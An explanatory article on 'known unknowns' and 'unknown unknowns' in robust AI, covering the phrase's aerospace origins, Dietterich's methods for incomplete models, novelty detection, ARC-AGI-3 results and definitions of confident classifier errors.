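# Known unknowns and unknown unknowns in robust AI

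## What the phrases mean and where they came from

A known unknown is a gap in knowledge that someone is aware of, and an unknown unknown is one that nobody concerned has noticed. Engineers in the American defence and aerospace industries were using both phrases in the 1960s, and Donald Rumsfeld made them famous in 2002 as US Secretary of Defense. Researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) later adopted them to describe two ways an automated system can fall short.

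A diagnosis program shows the difference. Suppose its designers gave it a list of three diseases (influenza, bacterial pneumonia and tuberculosis) and the records of many patients who had one of them. A woman comes in with a cough and a fever, and the program gives influenza 40%, pneumonia 35% and tuberculosis 25%. The diagnosis is uncertain, but the right answer is on the list, and a doctor who sees such close percentages will order another test. Then a man comes in with a fourth disease. The program still gives percentages only for the three diseases on its list, not for the one he has. The percentages may again be close together, or the program may give pneumonia 95% because his X-ray happens to resemble the pneumonia cases in the records. *AI in Open Worlds* (Dietterich, 2024) gives COVID-19 in chest X-rays as an example of the novelty that such systems encounter.

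### Rumsfeld's answer

At a Pentagon briefing on 12 February 2002, a journalist told Rumsfeld that reports showed no direct link between Saddam Hussein's government and terrorists seeking weapons of mass destruction. According to the Defense Department's transcript, Rumsfeld replied that reports of something not having happened always interest him. He then distinguished between known knowns, things "we know we know", known unknowns, things we know we do not know, and unknown unknowns, "the ones we don't know we don't know". He added that the last had tended to be the difficult ones for free countries. Many people thought the answer was gibberish, and in 2003 the British Plain English Campaign gave him its Foot in Mouth Award for it.

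He explained himself better four months later, at a press conference in Brussels whose transcript NATO (2002) published. He had reviewed the intelligence on several important countries, checking when each significant event took place and when anyone found out about it. Some events had stayed hidden for two years, others for six, and a few for as long as thirteen. Yet officials who read intelligence every day, he said, come to treat it as "essentially what exists" and base their threat assessments only on the known knowns and the known unknowns. His complaint about this procedure applies quite well to machines, because an assessment built from the available information has no entry for whatever that information omits.

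In the same answer, Rumsfeld offered "the absence of evidence is not evidence of absence" as another way of putting his point, but it is a different point. Missing evidence leaves open a question that someone has already asked, while an unknown unknown is a question nobody has asked. The journalist in February had asked whether Iraq was supplying terrorists, so by Rumsfeld's own definitions the answer was at most a known unknown.

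In the author's note to his memoir, *Known and Unknown*, Rumsfeld distinguishes known unknowns from unknown unknowns more clearly. He gives the exact extent of Iran's nuclear programme as a known unknown, a gap that the right questions might fill, and the attacks of 11 September 2001 as an unknown unknown. He also credits the economist Thomas Schelling, who blamed the American failure to foresee Pearl Harbor on a "poverty of expectations".

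### The engineers' slang

Rumsfeld says he first heard a variant of "known unknowns" in the late 1990s from William Graham, a former head of NASA, when both men sat on a commission on ballistic missile threats. By then engineers had been using such phrases for about thirty years.

In *unknown unknowns*, a posting to the American Dialect Society's mailing list, the lexicographer Jonathan Lighter (2011) traced the phrase "unknown unknowns" to 1969 Senate hearings on defence spending. A witness or document there describes the difficulty of estimating a fixed price for production when engineering development, "with all of its 'unknowns' and 'unknown unknowns'", is still to come. Lighter also had a snippet that seemed to come from a 1950 social work journal, but he could not confirm it. Both phrases appeared together in print shortly before the hearings, in December 1968, when the *Armed Forces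 Journal* reported Lieutenant General William Bunker's view that complex weapons bring two kinds of technical problem, the known unknowns and the unknown unknowns.

The phrase was common enough in the aerospace industry to acquire a short form, "unk-unk", which Lighter dates to 1969 at the latest. A *Time* article of 9 March 1970, quoted in the Double-Tongued Dictionary's *unk-unk* citations, describes aerospace men as having "a severe case" of them. *The Troubled Blue Yonder*, a 1971 *Time* report on the industry, gives two examples from the aircraft maker Lockheed. The company had agreed to develop and build the C-5A cargo plane at a price that later looked far too low, and its TriStar airliner depended on a cheap engine from Rolls-Royce. Both turned out to be full of unk-unks. After cost overruns on the C-5A, the Air Force cut its order from 115 planes to 81, and Lockheed lost $200 million.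 Rolls-Royce collapsed under its own unexpected costs, leaving Lockheed with 17 engines for the 178 TriStars it had sold.

Everyone in the business knew that new aircraft overrun their budgets, but the planners didn't know which particular faults would cause the overrun this time. The Double-Tongued Dictionary defines an unk-unk as a problem "that has not been and could not have been imagined or anticipated". Saying that a problem could not have been anticipated is much stronger than saying that it was not, so a company that calls its overrun an unk-unk is also saying that nobody is to blame. Alexander Kossiakoff's 2002 systems engineering textbook, in an extract quoted by the dictionary, uses a weaker definition, in which engineers spot known unknowns at the outset and single them out for study, while unknown unknowns come to light only during development. On that definition, an unknown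 unknown may be something that a more careful team would have listed. Likewise, the fourth disease may be new to medicine, or it may simply be one that the designers forgot.

### Four cells, and whose knowledge counts

Rumsfeld named three categories, but behind them are two yes-or-no questions: whether one has the information, and whether one is aware of having or lacking it. The possible answers make four cells. (The Johari window, a similar grid devised by the psychologists Joseph Luft and Harrington Ingham in 1955, sorts facts about a person by whether that person knows them and whether other people do.) Here are the four cells, with the diagnosis program as the example.

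| | Aware | Not aware |
|---|---|---|
| **Has the information** | Known known: the patient's temperature, which the program takes as an input | Unknown known: a travel history that sits in the hospital's files and that nobody thought to connect to the program |
| **Lacks the information** | Known unknown: which of the three listed diseases the patient has | Unknown unknown: a fourth disease, absent from the list |

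People disagree about what "unknown knowns", the cell of the grid that Rumsfeld left out, should mean. The philosopher Slavoj Žižek, writing in 2004 about the abuse of prisoners at Abu Ghraib, used the term for beliefs that a society holds but refuses to acknowledge. Rumsfeld defines it in two ways in Errol Morris's documentary *The Unknown Known* (2013). He first describes unknown knowns as things you think you know but turn out not to. This definition doesn't fit the grid, and it is close to what some machine learning researchers mean by an unknown *unknown*. Near the end of the film, he describes them as things you know without knowing that you know them, which does fit the grid.

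Robust AI is concerned with the bottom row, which contains the known unknowns and the unknown unknowns. People can solve the problem of unused information in a hospital's files by connecting the files.

Any such grid has to specify whose knowledge it describes. David Barnhart remarked, in the exchange with Lighter, that black holes were once an unknown unknown, and that what is unknown to one group may be known to another. The people who planned the attacks of September 2001 knew about them in advance. With a computer program, it is less obvious whose knowledge is meant, because a program does not know things in the way an official does. The usual solution is to read "known" as "represented". A known unknown is then something that the program's model represents but leaves uncertain, and an unknown unknown, in one sense, is something the model does not represent, even if doctors know it well.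 Dietterich draws this as a set of regions: a modelled universe, which the system's categories and features can represent; a known universe, which the designer knows about; and a possible universe, presumably without limit, beyond both. The fourth disease may be known to the designer but missing from the model, or unknown to the designer as well, and the program's output would be the same in either case.

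### The terms from machine learning

A *model* is the representation a system uses to predict or decide, made up of variables, categories, hypotheses and probabilities. In the diagnosis program it consists of the recorded symptoms and X-rays, the three diseases, and a large set of numbers linking them. Designers can write a model by hand or, in machine learning, have a computer adjust the numbers until the model fits a collection of examples. A *classifier* is a model that assigns each input to one category from a list.

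Dietterich and his colleagues built an image classifier to monitor the health of streams, since the mix of small creatures in the water is a clue to how polluted it is. Entomologists collected 100 specimens from each of 54 taxa (species or other groupings), and the team trained the classifier on photographs of them. It was about 90% accurate.

A model's *training data* is the set of examples used to set its numbers. Developers normally hold back other examples, the *test data*, and count the model's mistakes on those, because a model can do well on its training examples just by fitting their quirks. Both sets usually come from the same collection. If that collection has 54 kinds of insect, or three diseases, so does the test, and a good score is evidence only about more cases of those kinds.

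*Confidence* is the probability or score that a model attaches to its own prediction. A typical classifier first computes a raw score for each category, which may be any number, and then converts the scores into probabilities. For three diseases with scores s₁, s₂ and s₃, the probability of the first is

p₁ = exp(s₁) / (exp(s₁) + exp(s₂) + exp(s₃)),

and likewise for the other two. The exponential function makes every term positive, and dividing by the total makes the three results add up to 1. The program predicts the disease with the largest result, and that result is its confidence. The total in the denominator runs over the listed diseases only, so they share the whole of the probability between them whatever the patient has.

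*Calibration is the usual standard for judging a model's confidence. Of the predictions that a calibrated model makes at 90% confidence, 90% are right. Calibration is a property of a group of cases, so nobody can check it on a single patient. A calibrated program can also be useless for diagnosis. If the three diseases are equally common in a clinic, a program that gives each of them a probability of one third for every patient is perfectly calibrated there, but it doesn't help a doctor tell them apart. If the clinic's patients change, calibration can fail even though the program hasn't changed.

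In statistics, a distribution is the pattern of how often different cases occur. A *distribution shift* is a difference between the data developers used to train a model and the data the model receives in use. For example, influenza becomes more common in winter, which changes the proportions of the listed diseases. The hospital may also buy an X-ray machine that produces darker pictures, which changes how the diseases look. The list of diseases remains correct in both cases, but it becomes wrong if a new disease arrives.

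An *open world* is a setting where inputs, categories or events can occur that nobody listed in advance. Chess is closed, since the rules fix every piece and every legal move. A stream is an open world for the insect classifier, which covered 54 taxa. The United States has about 1,200 species of freshwater insect and the world about 76,000, and a net dragged through a stream also brings up leaves and trash. In 2011 a simple estimate put the equal error rate for telling new kinds from the 54 at 20%, meaning that a system tuned to make both errors equally often would miss 20% of new kinds and wrongly flag 20% of old ones as new. Dietterich concludes that the classifier, though 90% accurate on the 54 taxa, was not usable without a solution to this problem.

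### The entry into AI

In 2008, Eric Horvitz, a researcher at Microsoft, brought the open world to prominence in the field with "Artificial Intelligence in the Open World", his presidential address to the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI). The open world contrasts with what Dietterich calls closed-world design, where the engineer fixes the task, the set of diseases and symptoms, and the language for stating goals, then makes the program as good as possible within those limits. Dietterich summarizes Horvitz's message as saying that the open world is complex and that coping with it requires a combination of sensing, learning and reasoning. Complexity alone does not produce unknown unknowns, since a complicated model may still be able to represent everything that turns up, but this becomes less safe to assume as the setting gets more complicated.

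Rumsfeld's vocabulary entered AI by a separate route. In *Beat the Machine* (2011), Attenberg, Ipeirotis and Provost opened with his words and applied them to the errors of a classifier, such as one that screens web pages for hate speech on behalf of advertisers. They used "known unknowns" for cases where the classifier has low confidence and "unknown unknowns" for cases where it is confident and wrong, and they paid people to find the latter. Dietterich's 2016 AAAI presidential address, "Steps Toward Robust AI", returned to the open world and argued that AI systems must cope with failure modes and categories that their models leave out.

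The phrase "unknown unknown" now has two meanings in AI. It can refer to an *unmodelled situation*, in which the model does not represent a relevant feature, category or cause, or to a *confident error*, a wrong prediction made with confidence above a chosen threshold. If the program gives the man with the fourth disease a 95% probability of pneumonia, his case is both. If it gives him three similar percentages, his case is only an unmodelled situation, and a doctor might well send him for more tests, though for the wrong reason.

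Can a formal theory, with definitions and theorems, cover what lies outside a model, when assigning a probability to an event seems to require describing it? If so, how much safer would that theory make a system that is already reading X-rays or driving a car?

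## Why every AI system acts on an incomplete model

Dietterich (2017), in *Steps Toward Robust Artificial Intelligence*, the published version of his 2016 address, argues that no AI system will have a complete and correct model of the world. In steps, the argument goes like this:

1. Nobody can model everything.
2. Even if somebody could, it would be a mistake to try, because learning a model of everything would take an enormous amount of training data.
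3. So every AI system has to act without a complete and correct model.
4. People are starting to use AI where a mistake can kill someone or black out a city.
5. So AI systems need to be robust to whatever their models omit, as well as to the uncertainties that their models represent.

### Potatoes in tailpipes

Dietterich bases his claim that nobody can model everything on two problems that AI researchers named long ago. The *qualification problem* is that nobody can list every precondition of an action. To start, a car needs fuel, a charged battery, working parts and a tailpipe with no potato in it. A designer can add the potato to the list, but a tennis ball or packed snow could also block the tailpipe. The *ramification problem* is that nobody can list every consequence of an action. Starting the car burns fuel and warms the engine, but it may also wake the neighbours or fill a closed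 garage with fumes.

Instead of listing every possible obstacle, a designer can give the engine a 98% chance of starting and let the other 2% cover potatoes, tennis balls and everything else. Engineers often do this, and it's sensible, but the 2% comes from past records, so it will be wrong in a town where stuffing tailpipes has become a popular prank. The model also doesn't list separate causes of failure, so it can't help a stranded driver work out that the tailpipe is blocked.

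The claim that a complete model would be undesirable rests on a rule of thumb from machine learning:

error rate ∝ model complexity / training data size.

A more complex model has more numbers to estimate from the data. Suppose the diagnosis program records ten yes-or-no facts about each patient. There are 1,024 possible combinations, and a large hospital might have seen most of them. With thirty facts there are over a billion combinations, and hardly any will appear in the records. In his talk *Robust Artificial Intelligence* (2017), Dietterich concludes, "We must deliberately oversimplify our models!"

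The formula is only a rough summary, as Dietterich admits. Read literally, it implies that a model with no complexity would never be wrong, because the formula counts the errors that come from fitting the quirks of a small data set but not those that come from a model being too crude. It also fits modern neural networks rather badly. Many of them predict well with more parameters (adjustable numbers) than training examples, so the parameter count is a poor measure of the relevant kind of complexity. This part of the argument is weaker than it looked in 2017, but the conclusion doesn't depend on it. Dietterich offers it only as a second reason, for readers who doubt that a complete model is impossible.

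An incomplete model often does no harm. The diagnosis program leaves out shoe size, and no patient is worse off. The argument also depends on the claim that some omissions matter and that designers can't always tell in advance which ones. The aerospace industry's unk-unks make that claim easy to accept, and the potato is a small example of it.

The danger depends on what the system does. A mistake by a program that places advertisements does little harm. Dietterich worries about driverless cars, surgical robots, automated share trading, control of the electricity grid and autonomous weapons. Trading programs act too fast for anyone to check each trade. A flaw in one battlefield robot could be present in every copy, and he favours a treaty banning such weapons. These systems also have to withstand careless operators, cyberattacks and badly specified goals, such as telling a driverless car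 to get to the airport as soon as possible. But he thinks unknown unknowns would remain even if engineers solved all of those problems.

### Three periods of AI

Dietterich also sorts the history of AI by what researchers treated as unknown. From 1958 to 1984 they worked mainly on known knowns, such as theorem proving, chess and planning in toy worlds made of blocks. In chess, the best move may be uncertain, but only because the program can't calculate far enough ahead.

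From about 1980, researchers worked on problems like medical diagnosis, where a program observes symptoms and must infer a hidden disease. Judea Pearl and his colleagues developed practical ways to do this with probabilities. The designer lists the uncertain variables and defines one probability distribution over all of them, which the program updates as observations come in. The program with three diseases belongs to this period, which Dietterich names after the known unknowns.

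He believed that by 2017 AI had entered a third period, that of the unknown unknowns. This overlaps with the second period, which he dates "to the present". His description of the third period lists what researchers must develop, so it reads more like a research agenda than history.

### Four ideas for known unknowns

His article collects eight ideas for making AI robust. The four for known unknowns are robust optimization, regularization, risk-sensitive objectives and robust inference.

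Many AI programs search for the best option according to a model. Dietterich points out that the best option often lies at the edge of what the model allows, where the model is also most likely to be wrong. Suppose a factory makes two products, and a planner wants the most profitable mix that fits into the available machine hours. The best plan uses every hour, so if the products take slightly longer to make than the planner estimated, the factory can't carry it out.

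*Robust optimization* brings in an imaginary adversary. The planner gives a range for each uncertain number, the adversary picks the most harmful values within those ranges, and the planner looks for the plan that does best against him. Such plans tend to be very poor, because the adversary can make everything go wrong at once. The remedy is to give him a budget. If δ₁, δ₂ and so on are his changes to the numbers, their sizes must satisfy

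|δ₁| + |δ₂| + … ≤ B,

so an adversary who spends heavily on slowing down one machine has less left for the others. With B at zero the planner gets the original plan back. By raising B step by step, she can see how much profit each bit of extra safety costs.

*Regularization* is the standard protection against fitting the quirks of the training data. The computer minimizes its errors on the training examples plus a penalty, λ times the complexity of the model. Dietterich cites a proof by Xu, Caramanis and Mannor that for one type of classifier, the linear support vector machine, this penalty has the same effect as preparing for an adversary who can move the training examples by a total distance of λ.

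A *risk-sensitive objective* changes what the program optimizes. Dietterich's example is a conservation plan that does well on average even though the species dies out 25% of the time. A more cautious planner could maximize the *conditional value at risk* (CVaR), the average of the worst outcomes, for instance the worst 10%. In his illustration, switching to this objective raises the average of the worst 10% from 3.06 to 3.94 but gives up many of the best outcomes.

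Caution of this kind also protects against errors in the model. Chow, Tamar and colleagues proved this in *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Decision-Making* (2015) for Markov decision processes, which are models where each action leads from one state of the world to another with a certain *transition probability*. Suppose a plan has ten equally likely outcomes, with losses of 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 10. The average loss is 5.5, and the average of the worst half is 8. Now let an adversary change the probabilities without making any outcome more than twice as likely as before. The adversary does the most damage by raising the five outcomes with the largest losses from 10% to 20% each and cutting the rest to zero. The expected loss is then 8, the same as the average of the worst half.

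Chow and colleagues extend this to plans with many steps. At each step t the adversary multiplies the transition probabilities by factors δₜ, keeping them a valid set of probabilities, and along any path the factors must satisfy

δ₁ × δ₂ × … × δ_T ≤ η.

The highest expected cost that an adversary with a budget of η can cause is exactly the average cost of the worst 1/η of outcomes. So a planner who guards against the worst 10% of outcomes is also guarding against an adversary with a budget of 10. The adversary can't make the worst happen at every step, because the factors multiply along the path.

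But the adversary can only multiply probabilities already in the model. In the diagnosis program, an adversary with a budget of 2 could double the probability of tuberculosis from 25% to 50%. He couldn't introduce the fourth disease, because it isn't among the states, and if the designers had listed it with a probability of zero, multiplying would leave it at zero. The theorem therefore protects only against wrong probabilities for things the model represents.

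*Robust inference* has the same limit. Some methods treat the model's numbers as uncertain, and others work with a set of probability distributions instead of one. In diagnosis, Adnan Darwiche and his collaborators choose the test most likely to lead to a diagnosis that further tests would not overturn. This could help the woman whose three percentages are close together, but it wouldn't help the man with the fourth disease, because his disease isn't on the list of possible diagnoses.

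### Four ideas for unknown unknowns

The other half of Dietterich's catalogue consists of detecting model failures, using causal models, keeping a portfolio of methods and expanding the model. Each was supposed to help with what the designers hadn't anticipated, so it's fair to ask how much they must have anticipated for it to work.

#### Detecting model failures

The stream-insect classifier shows why a system needs a way to detect that its model has failed. Its training divided the space of possible images into 54 regions, one for each taxon, so it gives every image the name of an insect, even a photograph of a leaf. Dietterich and his group hoped that leaves and unfamiliar insects would fall near the borders between regions, where confidence is low, so they tried rejecting low-confidence images. This method had the equal error rate mentioned earlier, which was more than 20% according to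 the 2017 article.

They then tried putting an *anomaly detector* in front of the classifier. The detector scores how unlike the training data each input is and rejects any input that scores above a threshold. To test this, they trained a detector on images of the letters A and B and showed it the whole alphabet. It did better than conformal prediction, an existing method of assessing a classifier's confidence, but to miss fewer than 5% of the new letters, it had to reject 50% of the As and Bs. A hospital with a detector like that would catch nearly everyone with a new disease but would also have to send half of its ordinary patients for review.

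Detection gets easier with more data. A monitor can compare the latest batch of inputs with the previous one and raise an alarm when the pattern changes, but the alarm comes too late for the first patients with the new disease. Dietterich suggests other signs of trouble. If a program that reads English text finds far too many Qs, either the text has changed or the program is failing. If a robot's estimate of its prospects falls as it approaches its goal, there may be a new obstacle.

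For each of these, someone has to choose what to measure and what to expect, and the surprise has to show up in that measurement. The insect project ran into this problem. The team first used black-and-white images because tests showed they were good enough to tell the listed insects apart, but colour turned out to be very useful for spotting insects that weren't on the list.

These experiments are old, but Dietterich's 2024 review of progress found that newer classifiers have the same difficulty. Dietterich reports a test in which a network trained on 80 kinds of object was shown 20 new kinds. Detectors that measured distances between the network's internal features did no better than guessing. A simpler method did better. It takes the largest of the raw scores for the learned categories, before they are converted to probabilities, and treats an input as new if that score is low. Detectors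 are usually judged by the chance that they rate a randomly chosen new item as stranger than a randomly chosen familiar one, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect detector. The simpler method achieved between 0.73 and 0.91.

He attributes this to the network detecting a lack of familiarity rather than novelty itself. To test this, he and a colleague blurred the objects in a set of images and recorded which internal features changed. Most of the largest raw score came from features that respond to familiar parts. An animal unlike any in the training data activates few of those features, so it gets a low score. But an elephant with wings still has everything that produces an elephant's score, so a network that has learned to recognize elephants will classify it as an elephant and ignore the wings. Likewise, a patient with both pneumonia and a new disease could pass as an ordinary case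 of pneumonia.

#### Causal models

A causal model represents what causes what, rather than what tends to occur together. Suppose a hospital uses a portable X-ray machine for patients too ill to leave their beds. A program might learn to associate the look of portable X-rays with pneumonia, and it would fail at a hospital that uses portable machines for everybody. A causal model would represent the link from infection to fluid in the lungs, which is the same at both hospitals.

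Causal models transfer better to new situations for this reason, and researchers have worked out formal conditions for when they do. Dietterich states the main one, that predictions in a new situation succeed "as long as the causal variables are the same". A fourth disease that fills the lungs with fluid is a new causal variable. A causal model therefore helps when the surroundings change but the causes don't, a common and important case of distribution shift, but it doesn't protect against a cause that nobody listed.

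#### Portfolios

Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI, observed that people usually know several ways to do something, so if one fails they can try another. Dietterich cites SATzilla as evidence that this approach is valuable. SATzilla is a program for satisfiability problems, which involve finding true or false values for a set of variables that make a long logical formula true. It first runs two solvers for a few seconds each. If both fail, it computes 48 features of the problem and uses them to choose one of seven solvers for the remaining time. On a collection of 1,490 problems, with a limit of 1,200 seconds each, SATzilla solved 92%, while the best single solver solved 80%.

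This works because a solver can quickly check whether its answer is right, even if finding it takes hours. Dietterich notes that a group of machine learning models has no such check. If three diagnosis programs learned from the same hospital records, they could all confidently diagnose the man with the fourth disease as having pneumonia, and their agreement would be very weak evidence that they were right.

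SATzilla is also doubtful evidence about unknown unknowns. The formula specifies the problem completely. The only uncertainty is which of several listed solvers will finish in time, and that looks like a known unknown.

Dietterich proposed knowledge-level portfolios, in which an AI system understands things in several ways. Minsky noted that a child can recognize a toy arch by its structure, two uprights with a block across the top, or by its function, since anyone pushing a toy car through it has to change hands. An oddly shaped arch may fail the structural test but pass the functional one. Such a system would have more chances of getting an unusual case right, provided at least one of its ways of understanding fit the case. In 2017, Dietterich thought nearly all AI systems understood things in only one way.

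#### Expanding the model

The last idea is to put more into the model. Dietterich mentions Cyc, a decades-long project to write down common sense as logical statements, and the huge networks of facts that search companies maintain. He warns that every addition may introduce an error, which the program's inferences can then spread, leaving the larger model less accurate than the smaller one. Search companies can tolerate this because they process millions of queries a day and people notice the mistakes, but a program that controls a power grid handles fewer cases in which people could catch an error.

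Expanding a model also requires somebody to know what to add. Expansion conflicts somewhat with the instruction to oversimplify. The two are compatible only if the data grow along with the model, and the data have grown enormously since 2017.

### Do large models represent almost everything?

In 2017 Dietterich could say that AI systems failed mainly because they had "a model of almost nothing". That description doesn't fit large language models, which have learned from a substantial part of the web and can discuss potatoes in tailpipes, COVID-19 and the insects of American streams. So perhaps his argument was right in 2017 but no longer holds.

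Dietterich concedes much of this. He divides the open world into regions, and in his 2024 review he describes the modelled universe of such systems as "nearly identical" to the known universe. He also expects these systems to handle new things better. His example is the Onewheel, a motorized board that balances on a single wheel, which may not have appeared in a driverless car's training data. A network that has learned from images of almost everything should have the features to represent a Onewheel and distinguish it from known objects. But he leaves the possible universe outside the modelled universe, and he adds that what these models have learned may be unreliable.

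A stronger form of the objection is that a language model, unlike the diagnosis program, doesn't have to choose from three diseases. It can write "this looks like none of the usual infections" and describe a new illness in familiar terms. Perhaps it can represent anything that can be put into words. If so, the claim that nobody can list everything loses much of its force, since the model doesn't work from a list.

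This is partly right, but it changes the meaning of "represent". We can tell whether the diagnosis program represents a disease by reading its list. A language model might answer correctly when someone asks whether a potato can stop a car from starting, yet never mention potatoes when someone asks why the car won't start. It represents the potato in the first conversation, but in the second it might as well not, and only the second matters to a stranded driver. Many systems in use also have a fixed list of outputs, however much their underlying networks have learned, and the old argument still applies to them unchanged.

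Experiments can partly answer whether a large model can cope with rules it hasn't been told, and the evidence has changed quickly.

### Unfamiliar games

The ARC Prize Foundation, which builds tests of general intelligence for AI, designed one in which the player has to navigate what *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) calls "unknown unknowns". The test consists of small video games on a grid of 64 by 64 cells in 16 colours. The player gets no instructions, not even about what counts as winning, and has to work out the rules by trying things. The games need only basic notions like objects, symmetry and gravity, and contain no words or cultural symbols. Ten members of the public tried each game, and the foundation considered only games that at least two of them could finish.

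The score measures efficiency as well as success. For each level, the foundation divides the number of moves in the human baseline by the number the AI took and squares the result, so an AI that takes twice as many moves as the baseline gets 25%. Unfinished levels score zero. When the test came out in March 2026, the best system, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50%. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, OpenAI's new model scored 62.7% on 3 September.

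That is the best like-for-like comparison available, but it is approximate because ARC Prize reworded its standard prompt between those dates. *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3* records that the new prompt invites models to carry notes forward from one move to the next. Opus 4.8 led at that point with 1.5%, so the new wording can't account for much of the rise.

The surrounding software affects the score far more. When ARC Prize tested Astra with software that uses OpenAI's own features for preserving the model's reasoning between moves and condensing long histories, the score rose to 99.9%. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* pointed out that OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 7.8% with the standard software, so its score should be compared with Astra's 62.7%, not with the 99.9% used in a widely repeated comparison. OpenAI had already found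 a similar effect with Sol, which *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes to letting the model keep its earlier reasoning. Some of the low scores earlier in the year therefore came from poor memory, not just from a failure to cope with novelty.

With OpenAI's features switched on, Astra used fewer moves than the human baseline on 96% of levels. In its notes, it reduced the games to compact rules, with a shorthand for where things were and what each control did. In a separate trial where it could run code, it began one maze game with a program for finding routes, added rules for combat when it met guards, and wrote another program to check its predictions against what happened. This is an example of Dietterich's eighth idea, expanding the model. The 2017 examples were projects that took years, whereas Astra expanded its model itself during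 the task.

ARC Prize does not think this shows that Astra can handle unmodelled situations in general. It calls the games deterministic and closed-ended, with a tightly bounded format, and says that they do not represent the open-endedness of the real world. The player has at most seven kinds of action, and the interface supplies all the information needed to win. A mistake wastes a few moves. Most importantly, the prompt in the original paper states that the model is playing a game and that its goal is to win, which signals from the start that there are rules to discover. There is no such signal when the man with the fourth disease arrives, because he looks like every other patient with a cough.

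The games may also be less new to AI systems than intended. The foundation believes that developers' training had come to cover its two earlier tests, by accident or on purpose. Google's Gemini 3, for instance, used the right colour code for the puzzles although the prompt never gave it. To prevent this, the foundation made the private games of ARC-AGI-3 unlike the public ones, and there is no evidence that Astra's result comes from such training. But if a developer trained a system on thousands of home-made games of the same type, a high score would mean that the developer had expanded the system's model beforehand. The score would be much weaker evidence of how the system handles something that nobody prepared it for.

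Dietterich's 2024 review describes a situation in which an AI system gets no sign that its model is incomplete. A driverless car is supposed to stay at least two metres away from pedestrians. A pedestrian sees it coming and jumps out of the way. The car finds that the distance never fell below two metres and records no problem, although it would have broken the rule if the pedestrian had stood still. A player of ARC-AGI-3, by contrast, can see that the level isn't over. Even a car as good as Astra at working out new rules might drive on, because nothing in its records would suggest that there was a rule to look for.

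## Unmodelled situations and confident errors are different things

The driverless car's designers left out the possibility that a pedestrian would have to jump clear, which makes the jump an unknown unknown in Dietterich's sense. It may not be one in the sense that Attenberg and colleagues introduced, which concerns wrong predictions, because the car may have predicted its distance from the pedestrian quite accurately.

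### The definitions

Dietterich defines unknown unknowns as "aspects of the world that are not captured by the system's models". The definition doesn't mention predictions, so it applies whether or not the system gets anything wrong.

The other definition is about mistakes. Attenberg and colleagues did not fix how confident a mistake had to be; they paid people a bonus that rose with the classifier's confidence in its wrong answer. Lakkaraju, Kamar and colleagues (2016), in *Identifying Unknown Unknowns in the Open World*, added a threshold, and Bansal and Weld (2018), in *A Coverage-Based Utility Model for Identifying Unknown Unknowns*, wrote the definition as a formula. Let M(x) be the model's prediction for an input x, y(x) the true label, c(x) the model's confidence and τ the threshold. The confident errors are all the inputs x with

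M(x) ≠ y(x) and c(x) > τ.

Both papers look only for inputs that the model wrongly assigns to a *critical class*, a category where such a mistake has serious consequences.

This definition is much easier to apply, because anyone with access to the model and to an *oracle*, meaning a source of true labels such as a doctor, can count confident errors. Finding everything a model leaves out would require a complete description of the world, which, by Dietterich's argument, nobody has. But the threshold τ is rather arbitrary. A wrong diagnosis at 80% confidence is an unknown unknown if τ is 0.65 and a known unknown if τ is 0.9, even though the program and the patient are the same.

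Researchers often conflate the two definitions. Lakkaraju and colleagues describe confident errors as "rooted in model incompleteness". Bansal and Weld say Dietterich uses "unknown unknowns" for errors caused by unmodelled aspects of the world, but he defines the term as the aspects themselves. Boult et al. (2021), in *Towards a Unifying Framework for Formal Theories of Novelty*, report that inconsistent terms caused difficulties in their own work across several research groups.

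### The white dog and the urn

Lakkaraju and colleagues illustrate confident errors with a classifier that tells cats from dogs. All the dogs in its training photographs are black, and all the cats are white or brown. The data also include the shape of the nose and eyes and the presence of whiskers, but colour alone separates the two groups perfectly, so the classifier may learn to use only colour. It would then label a white dog as a cat with high confidence.

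The white dog is both a confident error and an unmodelled situation. A model is the representation a system uses to decide, so if this classifier decides by colour alone, its model leaves out nose shape, even though nose shape is in the data and "dog" is one of the categories. The classifier also ignores the nose of a black dog but still gets the right answer, so an unmodelled situation doesn't always produce an error.

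A leaf in Dietterich's stream samples is unmodelled in a more obvious way, because it fits none of the 54 categories. But if the classifier labels it as a particular insect with only 30% confidence, the label is not a confident error, and a reviewer who checks doubtful cases will find it.

For the reverse case, suppose an urn holds 900 red balls and 100 blue ones. Somebody repeatedly draws a ball and puts it back, and a program given the correct numbers predicts each ball's colour. It always predicts red with 90% confidence, and is wrong about once in ten draws. With τ at 0.65, every one of these mistakes is a confident error. Yet the program's model includes both colours with the right probabilities, so the colour of the next ball is a known unknown by Rumsfeld's definitions.

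The program leaves out the positions of the balls and the movements of the hand, which determine the colour of each draw. The 10% already covers them, much as the 2% for an engine that won't start covered potatoes and tennis balls.

It is harder to tell whether anything is missing from a language model. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) sorts wrong answers by whether rewording the question gets a right one. If it does, the paper calls the error a semantic illusion. If none of the tested wordings does, and the model expresses no doubt, the error is a confabulation. In a semantic illusion the model can produce the fact, as with the potato that a language model mentions in one conversation and not in another, so the fact isn't missing in the way the fourth disease is. A confabulation suggests a gap but doesn't prove one, because testers can try only so many wordings, and the paper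 acknowledges that further ones may show the error to be a semantic illusion.

### How many errors to expect

The urn is a simple version of an objection to searching for confident errors, which Maurer and Bennette (2018) raised in *Facility Locations Utility for Uncovering Classifier Overconfidence*. Even a perfectly calibrated model makes mistakes above the confidence threshold τ, at the rate its confidence indicates. Researchers typically set τ at 0.65 for two-category problems, and 35% of the predictions at exactly that confidence should be wrong. Finding mistakes above τ may therefore show only that the model is performing as expected.

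Maurer and Bennette therefore compare the errors found with the errors that the confidence values imply. Their *standardized discovery ratio* is

errors found / sum of (1 − c(x)) over the cases checked.

They adapted it from a medical statistic that compares the number of deaths in a group of patients with the number expected from their initial risks. Suppose a reviewer checks 1,000 predictions made at 90% confidence. Each adds 0.1 to the expected number of errors, for a total of 100. If she finds 250, the ratio is 2.5, and only the extra 150 show overconfidence. If the cases are independent, chance alone would seldom move the count by more than about 20, so 110 errors would mean little, but chance would not explain 250. Nobody can tell which 150 are the extra ones, because overconfidence, like calibration, is a property of a group of predictions.

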